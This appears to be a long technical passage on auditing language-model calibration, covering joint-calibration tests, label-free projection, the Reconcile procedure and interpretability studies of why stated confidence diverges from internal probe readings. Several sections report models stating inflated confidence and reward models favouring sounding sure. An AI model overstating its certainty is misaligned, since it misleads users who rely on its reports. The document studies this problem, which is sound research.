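Write s for stated confidence and c for the probe's reading. Pick any set A of stated confidences and any set B of readings. If stated confidence is calibrated, adding up s over the answers in A gives the expected number of right answers among them. If the probe is calibrated, adding up c over the answers in B does the same. Subtract one total from the other, and the right answers that are in both sets cancel. What remains can't exceed the number of answers in A but not in B. For n answers,

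(1/n) Σ s over A − (1/n) Σ c over B ≤ share of answers in A but not in B

and the same must hold with the two scores exchanged.

For the swapped halves, let A contain only the stated confidence 0.9 and B only the reading 0.3. Both select the same answers, so the right side is zero, while the left side is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30. For the mismatched averages, let A and B contain everything. The left side is again 0.30 and the right side is zero. The steady report passes for every choice of A and B.

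The condition comes from a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann published in 1976. Two people who start from the same prior beliefs can't assign different probabilities to an event if those probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both figures, knows that the other knows them, and so on. The swapped halves are a case of this, because anyone who sees one score can infer the other. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera proved in 1995 that two scores about a yes-or-no event can both be calibrated if and only if they pass the inequality for every A and B. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) shows that the inequality is a quantitative version of Aumann's theorem that limits how far the averages can differ when the two groups of answers only partly overlap. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott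 and Toneian, 2026) bounds the disagreement between two people whose figures are only approximately common knowledge.

In the chemist's case, suppose the model states 95% on each of 100 answers and the probe gives 60% for 30 of them. The stated confidence implies five wrong answers in total, but the probe implies 12 among those 30 alone, so at least one score must be miscalibrated. If the probe gave 60% for only 12 answers, it would imply about five errors among them, and the two scores would be compatible as long as the probe gave close to 100% for the other 88. So a gap that appears in many of the model's answers is better evidence of miscalibration than a rare one, even though it makes the chemist's answer look less unusual.

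The low correlations that researchers measured between the two scores in ordinary models don't by themselves establish that either score was miscalibrated, because two calibrated scores can be uncorrelated. Suppose each score takes only two values, r and 1 − r, each half the time. Arieli and colleagues show that both can be calibrated if and only if they match on at least a share 2r − 1 of the questions. For values of 0.9 and 0.1, that minimum is 80%. For 0.75 and 0.25, it is 50%, and scores that match on only half the questions are uncorrelated. For two thirds and one third, calibrated scores can disagree on two thirds of the questions.

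To run the test, the auditor can make a table with a row for each stated confidence and a column for each probe reading, and count the answers in each cell. The auditor then tries to assign each cell a number of right answers, between zero and the cell's count, so that every row and column has the accuracy its label requires. If no assignment works, the two scores can't both be calibrated. A standard linear program can check this and find the smallest possible sum of calibration errors. Checking only ranges, such as "stated confidence of at least 90%", isn't enough, since Arieli and colleagues constructed a pair of scores that passes the check for every range but still can't be jointly calibrated.

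An auditor with three scores, such as stated confidence, a probe's output and sampling agreement, should test them all together rather than only in pairs. Arieli and colleagues prove that three independent scores, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, can't all be calibrated at once, even though they pass every pairwise test.

### The same condition as a betting problem

Suppose one person takes her probabilities from the stated confidences, which average 0.9, and another takes hers from the probe's readings, which average 0.6. A trader deals with both in tickets that pay 1 if an answer is right. The trader can buy a ticket for every answer from the second person and sell it to the first, making an average of 0.3 per answer however many are right.

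The trader may base the offer to each person only on that person's own figure. Without this rule, the trader could make a sure profit from any disagreement. With the steady report, for example, the trader could buy at 0.6 and sell at 0.9 on the first half, then buy at 0.3 and sell at 0.6 on the second. Under the rule, the trader must offer the first person the same deal every time, because her figure never changes, and so can no longer guarantee a profit.

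Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, call two scores mutually calibrated if some assignment of outcomes would make both calibrated, given how they vary together. This is equivalent to saying that no sure profit is possible. The name can mislead, because mutual calibration shows only that the scores don't contradict each other, and both may still be badly wrong about the actual outcomes.

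### What a calibrated reference adds

Kong and colleagues then assume that one score, the reference, is calibrated, and ask whether the other, the primary score, can be improved without labels. They look for a rule that replaces each value of the primary score with a new one. The new values must do at least as well as the original ones on a measure such as the Brier score whatever the unseen outcomes are, and better in at least one case. They prove that such a rule exists exactly when the two scores are not mutually calibrated.

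One direction is easy to explain. If the scores are mutually calibrated, the primary score is already calibrated under some possible answer key. Changing the primary score's values would worsen its Brier score under that key, and the auditor can't rule the key out.

When mutual calibration fails, the method first finds every set of replacement values that would be accurate under some answer key that keeps the reference calibrated. It then chooses the set closest to the original values, a step called projection. For the Brier score, closeness means average squared distance. The permitted sets form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Moving from outside such a region to its nearest point brings you closer to every point in it. One of these points is the truth, so the score improves by at least the squared distance moved, even though nobody knows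 which point it is.

In Kong and colleagues' example, a primary score gives 10% on half the cases and 70% on the other half, while a calibrated reference gives 50% on all of them. The replacement values must average 50%, and the pair closest to the original scores is 20% and 80%. Using this pair lowers the Brier score by exactly 0.01, however often the event happens in each half. The theorem guarantees this improvement, but the new values may still be far from calibrated. If the event happens half the time in both halves, each value is 30 points off.

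If the auditor trusts the probe, the method replaces the 0.9 in the mismatched averages with 0.6 and exchanges the two stated values in the swapped halves. It leaves the steady report alone, even though the probe's readings would serve the user much better there if they are calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.15 compared with 0.24 for a constant 0.6. The theorem doesn't cover replacing a stated confidence with a different score, because it applies only to rules that change a stated confidence based on its own value.

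The mathematics also doesn't determine which confidence to use as the reference. If the auditor trusted the stated 0.9 instead, the same method would raise the probe's readings from 0.8 and 0.4 to 1.0 and 0.8.

### Trials on base and instruction-tuned models

Kong and colleagues tested the method on models of about 8 billion parameters from three families. They used the base model as the reference and the instruction-tuned version as the primary. The tuned version was more accurate in most cases but worse calibrated. They fitted the replacement rule on ungraded multiple-choice questions and applied it to other questions without consulting the base model again.

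The table gives the ECE on two of the three question sets, academic subjects and common sense. The last column shows results for temperature scaling, which uses labels to fit a single adjustment.

| Model and questions | Base | Tuned | Tuned, after projection | Tuned, adjusted with labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, academic | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| LLaMA-3.1, academic | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
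| Ministral-3, academic | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3, common sense | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| LLaMA-3.1, common sense | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.047 |
| Ministral-3, common sense | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.111 |

Projection cut the error by more than 40% in every case, and accuracy hardly changed. In three of the six rows, it did better than the method that used labels.

For an auditor, the main limitation is that both scores were token probabilities. The tuned models wrote out their reasoning first, and the researchers then read the probabilities of the answer options. The researchers never asked either version how confident it was. The experiments therefore show that one internal reading can correct another, but they don't show whether the method works as well on stated confidence.

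LLaMA is the weakest case, although its base model had the lowest ECE of the three on both sets of questions. Kong and colleagues attribute the weak result to the base model giving low confidence unusually often, which made it a less informative reference. A control experiment confirmed that a vague reference can be perfectly calibrated and still contradict very little. The researchers shuffled the answer options and used a reference that gave every option the same probability. This reference is calibrated by construction, but it reduced Qwen3's error on the academic questions only from 0.127 to 0.115.

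The results also depend on rounding. In the table, Kong and colleagues rounded confidence to the nearest 0.01. With steps of 0.002, LLaMA's error on the academic questions fell from 0.134 to 0.051, but Qwen3's rose from 0.035 to 0.099. Finer steps keep more detail but leave fewer questions at each value, so an auditor should choose the step size before looking at the results.

### When the reference is imperfect

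Real references are never perfectly calibrated. For these, Kong and colleagues prove that the improvement is at least

A − B√ε

where A is the improvement guaranteed by a perfect reference, B measures how far the projection moves the scores, and ε is the reference's average calibration error, added up over all possible outcomes. For a yes-or-no event, ε is twice the usual calibration error.

This bound is very cautious. With mismatched averages and the Brier score, A is 0.18 and B is about 0.85 when the score counts both outcomes, as the theorem does. The guarantee then holds only if the probe's usual calibration error is below about 2 points. But a direct calculation shows that changing 0.9 to 0.6 helps whenever the model's accuracy is below 75%, so the change would still help if the probe's average were up to 15 points too low. Several base models in the table have errors well above 2 points,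 so their results are evidence that the method often works rather than examples of the guarantee.

Ministral on common sense did better than the bound would suggest. Its base model was only slightly better calibrated than the tuned one, but projection produced a lower error than either. Averaging the two models' confidences reduced the error further, to 0.023, which suggests that one model's confidence was too high and the other's too low. An auditor can't count on errors cancelling like this.

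Someone also has to justify the choice of reference, and that usually relies on graded answers from some source, even though the correction itself uses none. Kong and colleagues estimated how many graded answers it took to confirm that a base model was better calibrated than its tuned version. The average was below 200 in eight of nine cases and 750 in the other.

### Estimating the calibration curve of stated confidence

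With a second assumption, the auditor can estimate how accurate the model is at each level of stated confidence. Start from the fact that accuracy at stated confidence s is an average over the probe readings that occur there:

P(right | s) = average of P(right | s, c) over answers with stated confidence s

Suppose first that the report adds no information about correctness once the probe's reading is known. Then P(right | s, c) = P(right | c). Suppose also that the probe is calibrated, so that P(right | c) = c. Together these give

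P(right | s) = average of c over answers with stated confidence s

The auditor groups the answers by stated confidence and averages the probe's readings in each group. Here is an invented example with 200 ungraded answers.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Average probe reading | Estimated overstatement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

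The estimated ECE is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.14 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 0.18.

If the probe reads 10 points too high throughout, the estimated accuracy is also 10 points too high. The error can be larger if the other assumption fails, meaning that stated confidence helps predict correctness even when the probe reading is known. For example, if the roles in the steady report are reversed, the probe always gives 0.6, while the model states 0.9 on one half of the questions and 0.3 on the other. If the stated figures are exactly right, the probe is calibrated too, because 60% of the answers are correct. But the estimated accuracy is 0.6 at both levels, so a perfect report looks 30 points off everywhere. The auditor can test this assumption on labeled questions by checking whether, among answers with the same probe reading, those with higher stated confidence are right more often.

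Without the second assumption, a calibrated probe gives only a range for the accuracy of answers with a given stated confidence. Suppose the probe gives 0.6 for each of 100 answers, so 60 are right and 40 are wrong. If the model states 95% on 50 of them, those 50 could include all 40 wrong answers or none, so their accuracy is between 20% and 100%. If it states 95% on 90 of them, between 50 and 60 of the 90 are right, so their accuracy is between 56% and 67%, and the model must be overstating its confidence on those answers as a group. Stated confidence often bunches near the top of the scale, which helps the auditor because the second assumption matters less when nearly every answer has the same stated confidence.

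### Using labels to find which score is wrong

The methods so far either leave open which score is wrong or assume that one is right. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, settle the matter with outcomes. Their procedure, called Reconcile, takes two forecasts and works as follows:

1. Find the cases where the forecasts differ by more than a chosen amount, and separate those where the first is higher from those where it is lower.
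2. In each group, use labels to compare the actual average outcome with each forecast's average.
3. Take the forecast and group with the largest error, after allowing for the size of the group, and shift that forecast by the difference throughout the group.
4. Repeat until the forecasts differ by more than the chosen amount on only a small share of cases.

Apart from small rounding effects, each shift lowers the Brier score by the group's share of all cases times the square of the shift. Since a Brier score can't fall below zero, the procedure has to stop.

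Suppose the stated confidence averages 0.9, the probe's confidence averages 0.6, and the labels show that 72% of answers are right. The stated confidence is off by 18 points and the probe's by 12, so Reconcile first lowers the stated confidence to 0.72, which improves its Brier score by 0.032. Label-free projection, which relies on the probe being right, would have lowered it to 0.6.

Reconcile also changes the steady report, which projection leaves unchanged. If the probe is calibrated, the labelled answers are 90% correct where the probe gives 0.9 and 30% correct where it gives 0.3. Reconcile therefore shifts the report from 0.6 to 0.9 in the first group and to 0.3 in the second, which lowers its Brier score from 0.24 to 0.15. The original report was calibrated overall, but it was too low on average in the first group and too high in the second.

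A few dozen graded answers would usually be enough to tell 60% accuracy from 90% in a single group. Reconciling two forecasts almost everywhere takes many more. If α is the share of cases on which disagreement may remain and ε is the smallest gap between forecasts that counts as disagreement, the number of labels needed grows roughly with 1/(α³ε²), however complicated the forecasting models are. The labels must be new, so the auditor can't reuse the ones that trained the probe. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues ran the reconciliation procedure on five labeled datasets, covering subjects such as credit and reoffending, and it quickly made the predictions of pairs of models almost identical (*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, 2025).

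Once the auditor has labels, they can test calibration by checking each score separately. Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2024) prove in *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* that when the outcomes are known, the way the scores vary together imposes no further constraint. Comparing the scores is still useful for finding groups of answers where a calibrated score could be more accurate.

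### When both readings share an error

Suppose the stated confidence and the probe's reading are both 0.9 on every question, and the model gets half of them right. Both scores are 40 points too high, but there is no gap between them. The scores are mutually calibrated, so projection changes nothing. The label-free calibration curve looks perfect, because the average reading among answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 is 0.9. Reconcile stops before it uses any labels, because it acts only where forecasts disagree. Roth and colleagues stress that their procedure guarantees that forecasts agree, but not that they are correct.

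The average overconfidence of a report can be split exactly into two parts:

average s − accuracy = (average s − average c) + (average c − accuracy)

The overconfidence in a model's stated confidence has two parts. The first is the average gap between stated confidence and the internal reading, which the auditor can measure. The second is the internal reading's own overconfidence, which the auditor can't measure without labels or some other reason to trust the reading. If stated confidence is on average 10 points above the reading, and the reading is itself 20 points too high, stated confidence is 30 points too high.

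The two figures are likely to share errors when they come from the same network, as Zhang and colleagues found with token probabilities and Lu found with probes. If the chemist's model is wrong about compound A because it is wrong about the protein, its stated confidence and its internal reading could both be 95%, and the auditor would find no gap.

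## Why stated and internal confidence come apart

At least four things could produce the 35-point gap in the chemist's case. The network may compute a good estimate of its chance of being right but lose that estimate before it writes the number. Its estimates may reach the output ranked correctly but all too high. The stated figure may measure something other than the chance of being right, such as how likely the model is to stick to its answer. Or training on people's preferences may have taught the model to sound sure.

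The right correction depends on why stated and internal confidence differ. If the stated confidence is on a shifted scale, a single adjustment corrects it, and fitting that adjustment requires no access to the network. If the stated confidence leaves out information, that information can be recovered only from the hidden states. If the stated figure measures something other than confidence, rescaling won't make it a good guide to whether, for example, compound A binds more tightly than compound B. More than one explanation can hold at once, since training could have shifted the scale.

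### A rating stored just after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model works out the confidence it states. The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break, and then a request to rate that answer.

The hidden state at any token depends only on that token and the ones before it. So if the state at the line break contains a rating, the network computed that rating before it processed the request for one.

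The hidden state at the line break does seem to contain a confidence estimate. The researchers calculated the difference between the average hidden states for high and low ratings. Adding this difference to the line-break state raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered stated confidence. The effect was largest in layers 21 to 25. The same intervention worked best in layers 30 to 35 at the last token before the rating, and had no effect at the token just after the line break. The researchers also copied the line-break state from an answer with a low confidence rating into the processing of an answer with a high one. The high rating dropped, although the text of the question and answer hadn't changed.

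Next they cut links between tokens, using a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. When they cut the last token's links to the question and answer, the rating changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control. When they cut its link to the line break, the rating changed in up to 21% of cases. This modest effect vanished with a longer prompt, perhaps because the information also travelled through the tokens in between.

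The stored rating differs from the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the model's internal state at the line break explained 38%. Interventions at the token where the model begins its answer did not change the rating. An auditor who subtracts a token probability from a stated confidence is therefore comparing two partly separate assessments, so some gap is likely even if neither has lost information.

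The abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues also found that stated confidence and calibrated token probability had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 in four models, including GPT-4o. Each measure helped predict when the model would decline to answer. In Gemma, the hidden state just before the answer predicted both measures, and after the researchers controlled for that state, neither measure helped predict the other. They call the two measures "lossy readouts" of a richer state. But that state distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than token probability did (AUROC 0.59 versus 0.62), so the information lost in the readouts doesn't seem to be about which answers were right.

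### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that information is lost. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on maths, trivia, academic subjects and common misconceptions. They prompted the models to give only an answer, to rate their chances without solving the problem, or to give both an answer and a rating.

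The researchers measured accuracy on each question as the share of 50 attempts that were right. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe's output correlated with that share at 0.80, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when it only rated its chances. On test questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

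Miao and Ungar then compared the probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles, and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

Stated confidence can still be related to accuracy when the confidence and accuracy probes have perpendicular directions. Height and weight have perpendicular axes on a graph, but taller people still tend to be heavier. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, which each have a variance of 1 across questions and have a correlation of 0.8. The accuracy probe reads h₁ and the confidence probe reads h₂. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the cosine between them is 0, but their readings have a correlation of 0.8.

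The reverse can happen too. A probe that reads h₂ − 0.8h₁ has weights of (−0.8, 1), and its cosine with the accuracy probe is −0.62. Yet the two readings are uncorrelated, because

Cov(h₁, h₂ − 0.8h₁) = 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0

The cosine between two sets of weights isn't enough to tell whether their readings rise and fall together, because that also depends on how the hidden states vary from question to question.

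Other checks in the same study are better evidence. Miao and Ungar found ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence. When they removed all ten accuracy directions from the hidden states, a probe for stated confidence kept 96 to 99% of its explained variance. When they removed the confidence directions instead, the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96%. Neither set of directions explained more than 6% of the variance in the other quantity. The best-matched combinations of the two sets had a correlation of up to 0.40, so the two quantities are largely separate but not unrelated.

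### The reversal when a model rates and solves together

Miao and Ungar also computed the difference between the average hidden states for high and low stated confidence, and did the same for high and low accuracy. When the model only rated its chances, the cosine between the two differences reached +0.26 at layer 21. When the prompt asked it to rate and solve together, the cosine was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that signs of effort inflate confidence on the hardest problems.

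That explanation is hard to accept because they prompted the model to give its rating before its solution, and they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The reversal therefore appeared before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem may well change the hidden states, but reasoning written later can't have contaminated them. And as the two-number example shows, a cosine of −0.63 doesn't mean that stated confidence falls as accuracy rises.

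The steering results are clearer. Miao and Ungar looked for a direction in the model's internal state that controls its stated confidence. They added notes to the rating prompt, ranging from a warning that the model is probably wrong to encouragement to trust its reasoning, then subtracted the average state for low ratings from the average for high ratings on the same question. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding this direction raised average stated confidence on maths from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. A direction found on maths also worked on the other question sets, though only weakly in Qwen, and directions from base models changed the stated confidence of the tuned versions.

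This direction affects the stated figure, but it may not represent the model's assessment of itself. The notes included instructions on how sure to sound, so the direction could reflect compliance with them. To show that the model's accuracy estimate doesn't affect the stated figure, Miao and Ungar would need to steer along the *accuracy* direction and find that the figure doesn't change. They steered only along the confidence direction.

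### The right order on the wrong scale

Information can also reach the output without helping the user. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, 1,200 logic problems. Each asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and in half of them it did. The model answered YES every time, so it got exactly half right.

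Its output logits were more informative. The margin is

m = x_YES − x_NO

where x_YES and x_NO are the logits of the two answers. If the model has to pick one of the two, it picks YES whenever m is above zero. Valid conclusions tended to have higher margins than invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887, but all 1,200 margins were positive. Their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. It is as if the valid conclusions had margins of 5 and 4 and the invalid ones 3 and 2: a cut-off of 3.5 would sort them perfectly, but the model's cut-off is 0.

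A probe on the hidden states scored 0.964 on forms of argument that it hadn't been trained on. When a model's answers are uninformative, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to work out why.

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | Move the cut-off |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Read the hidden states |
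| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | None, since there is no verdict to recover |

Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated. Moving the cut-off for the margin to a position fitted on other forms of argument raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect for much the same reason, since it lowered the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and largely preserved the order of the margins. The probe outperformed the margin by 0.076, and this gap reflects information present inside the model but missing from the margin. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the gap was 0.008.

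The researchers also tested the model on a task where they expected to find little. The prompt described an ant's moves on a grid and gave a final position, and the model had to say whether that position was right. For routes of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, so the verdict was essentially absent from both. For two or three moves, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70, which suggests that the model had worked out part of the answer and that some of it didn't reach the output.

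Some failures don't fit the three diagnoses. When the prompt replaced YES and NO with the letters A and B, the AUROC of the 4-billion-parameter model's margin fell to 0.03 in one version. The margin's ranking was almost completely reversed, which no choice of cut-off can fix. The probe's high score on the logic problems also came partly from how plausible the conclusions sounded on their own, since a probe that never saw the premises scored 0.817.

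### Does a shifted scale explain stated percentages?

Villuri and colleagues studied verdicts, and a stated percentage could behave differently. A simple check is whether stated confidence ranks answers as well as the internal reading does. It should if the only error is a constant shift, because adding 30 points to every figure doesn't change their order.

Stated confidence often ranks answers worse than internal confidence does. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that a measure of spread in the token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence. Ties explain very little of this weakness in Qwen3-32B. If stated confidence were just internal confidence on a shifted scale, with many figures tied at the top, using the probabilities of the digits to break the ties should restore the ranking. Merdjanovska and colleagues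 tried this, and the ranking barely improved.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found a small set of components that push up stated confidence on wrong answers in two tuned models with 3 billion parameters. These components are mostly in the middle and later layers and act at the last token before the rating. Replacing the output of the top ten with an average value cut the expected calibration error of stated confidence on trivia from 0.492 to 0.295 in Qwen2.5-3B, and from 0.570 to 0.018 in Llama-3.2-3B.

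The stronger intervention, with an ECE of 0.018, had a Brier score of 0.161. Despite its lower ECE, this was worse than the 0.146 of a gentler intervention that left the ECE at 0.063. The most likely explanation is that the stronger intervention pulled nearly every stated confidence down towards the model's overall accuracy, which fixes calibration without separating right answers from wrong ones.

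The way Zhao and colleagues found these components also fits poorly with the shifted-scale explanation. They started from wrong answers that the model rated highly, swapped in the correct answer, and kept the cases where the rating fell. In those cases, the model rated the wrong answer too highly and also ranked it above the correct one. Because they selected for such cases, we can't tell from this how common they are.

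### Confidence as readiness to commit

If stated confidence ranks answers poorly by correctness, it may rank them well by something else, such as whether the model will commit to them. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in two stages. In the first, the model answered a question and then, in a separate request, rated how likely its answer was to be right. In the second, it saw the question and its answer again and chose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". The prompts in the first stage did not mention this choice.

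Kumaran ran the experiment on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B, without reasoning, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The decision-truth gap measures which outcome a confidence score predicts better:

decision-truth gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

| Confidence score | Range of gaps | Median gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated as one of ten labels | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
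| Stated as a number | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated token probability | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

The median for stated numbers leaves out one combination of model and question set, in which more than 98% of the ratings were 100.

Token probability predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, and it predicted the later decision about equally well. Stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68, and it usually predicted the decision much better. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit. On that view, the chemist's 95% means that the model would stand by compound A, not that compound A would be right 95 times in 100.

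### Could a simple cut-off explain it?

A positive gap isn't enough to establish this. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% equally often, and abstains whenever its figure is below 75%. Its stated confidence then predicts whether it abstains perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.67, because some of the confident answers are wrong and most of the doubtful ones are right. The gap is therefore 0.33, even though the model's stated confidence measures only its chance of being right.

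To test this alternative, Kumaran used calibrated token probability, c, as a stand-in for the model's evidence, and removed from stated confidence, s, whatever a straight line could predict from it:

residual = s − (a + b × c)

Kumaran reasons that if stated confidence is only evidence plus noise, the part of it that token probability can't predict should predict neither the later decision nor whether the answer is correct. For ratings given as labels, this residual predicted the later decision in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, which is no better than chance. The part of token probability that stated confidence couldn't predict still predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). Also adjusting for question difficulty made almost no difference.

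This test does not fully rule out the alternative, however. In Kumaran's cut-off account, the model abstains when its *stated figure* is too low, so any error in that figure carries over to the decision. Suppose the evidence supports 70%, but familiar wording lifts the stated figure to 90%, and the model commits because of it. The extra 20 points would predict the decision but not correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found. The test is evidence against a model that decides on the evidence alone and adds unrelated noise when it reports its confidence. Either way, part of the stated figure predicts the later decision but not whether the answer is right. It makes little difference to the chemist whether that part is called commitment or a persistent error of self-assessment.

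Kumaran also probed Gemma 4's hidden state just after the answer, before the model had seen the choice between committing and abstaining. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, and another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.66. At the last token of the question, before the options and the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. The cosine similarity between the two probes was −0.01, which needs the same caution as Miao and Ungar's.

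The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is not very surprising, because the decision is the model's own output, computed from nearly the same text, whereas correctness depends on facts the model may not have. The decision probe also beat the best combination of stated confidence and token probability by about 0.12. This result is more informative, because it means the hidden state holds information about the coming decision that neither score captures.

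A steering test supports a causal link between stated confidence and abstention. Kumaran built one activation direction from high and low stated confidence and another from high and low token probability, then removed the part they shared from each. Steering Gemma 4 towards low stated confidence as it decided whether to answer made it abstain more often, and steering it the other way had a smaller effect. Steering along the direction specific to token probability also changed abstention, so the decision seems to depend on both. In Gemma 3, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.80, which made them too similar for this test.

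### Reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the behavioural experiment on four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-oss-120B, with four sets of questions. The decision-truth gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16.

The comparison with token probability came out differently. Token probabilities were available for only seven combinations, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of them. A reasoning model has usually settled on its answer before it writes it, so on two of the question sets Kumaran stopped the reasoning at 95% of its length and read the probabilities there. After adjusting for token probability and for whether the answer was right, stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict the decision. But token probability is such a weak measure of evidence here that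 adjusting for it can't remove much of the evidence, so the cut-off account remains possible for these models.

In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) suggest that a reasoning model has no usable confidence to report until it has written its reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1-32B answered their 270 questions without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. The AUROC rose to 0.72 with about 220 tokens per answer and to 0.85 with about 3,400 tokens of reasoning. On factual questions, the first 200 tokens or so barely changed accuracy but raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84.

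The researchers then gave another model, GPT-4o-mini, only DeepSeek's reasoning text and measured how uncertain it was about the answer that would follow. GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as DeepSeek's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.841 versus 0.851). The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.57, so they ranked the answers somewhat differently.

Podolak and Verma's experiment shows that the text is enough for an equally good estimate, but it doesn't show what DeepSeek itself used. It therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the model has no directly accessible notion of its own uncertainty. In their work on stored ratings, Kumaran and colleagues also found a rating just after the answer in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, and found that information about confidence was spread across its reasoning. Both findings could be true if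 the model builds up evidence in the text and sums it up after the answer.

### What training adds

After a model has learned to follow instructions, developers often train it further against a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Two papers found that reward models penalise doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), plain statements got an average reward of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty got 0.82, and hedged statements got −1.86. People's own choices showed a bias against hedging but didn't favour added certainty, which was slightly more common in the answers they rejected. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested leaned towards responses with high stated confidence, even when two responses differed only in their confidence scores.

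Such a reward favors high stated confidence, whatever the model's hidden states contain. As expected, *Relying on the Unreliable* found that models trained on human feedback used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while base models and models with only instruction tuning used more expressions of doubt.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of six more recent models on academic multiple-choice questions. Tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised the ECE of token probabilities by 13.1 points, and the chat format added another 2.7. Stated percentages and labels also became less well calibrated in all six models. Tuning can therefore make a model more overconfident without widening the gap between its stated and internal confidence.

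The same researchers showed each tuned model an answer either as its own or as the user's. When the answer appeared as the model's own, stated percentages were 18 points higher on average, labels 27 points higher, and P(True) 16 points higher. Kim and Kang had found that giving a model its own answer back barely changed its rating, but they kept the answer in the model's turn. The rating seems to depend on whose turn the answer appears in. A model's readiness to stand by its own answer would explain why the same answer gets two different ratings, but a fixed shift in scale would not.

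Tuning doesn't always make calibration worse. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their tuned versions on a task of sorting requests by purpose. Tuning worsened the calibration of token probabilities in five pairs and improved it in three, roughly halving the ECE in two Qwen2.5 models. Villuri and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3-0.6B already leaned heavily towards YES, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so preference training can't have created that lean.

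### Which pattern to look for

Any of these causes could produce a single pair of figures such as 95% and 60%. To tell the causes apart, the auditor needs a few hundred chemistry questions with known answers, and for each question needs all the readings and a later request that the model commit or abstain. Access to the base version of the model helps show whether training is a cause. The patterns can overlap because training may have shifted a scale or made a stated figure follow commitment.

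| Cause | Stated confidence | Token probabilities | Probe trained on correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost information | Ranks right answers poorly, and rescaling doesn't help | Rank well if the loss comes after the answer, poorly if it comes before | Ranks new answers clearly better than stated confidence |
| Shifted scale | Too high or too low throughout, but ranks well once ties are broken | Rank about as well as stated confidence | Ranks little better than the other two |
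| A different quantity | Predicts whether the model will commit better than whether it is right | Predict both about equally well in models that don't reason first | Adds information about correctness, but predicts commitment less well than a probe trained on it |
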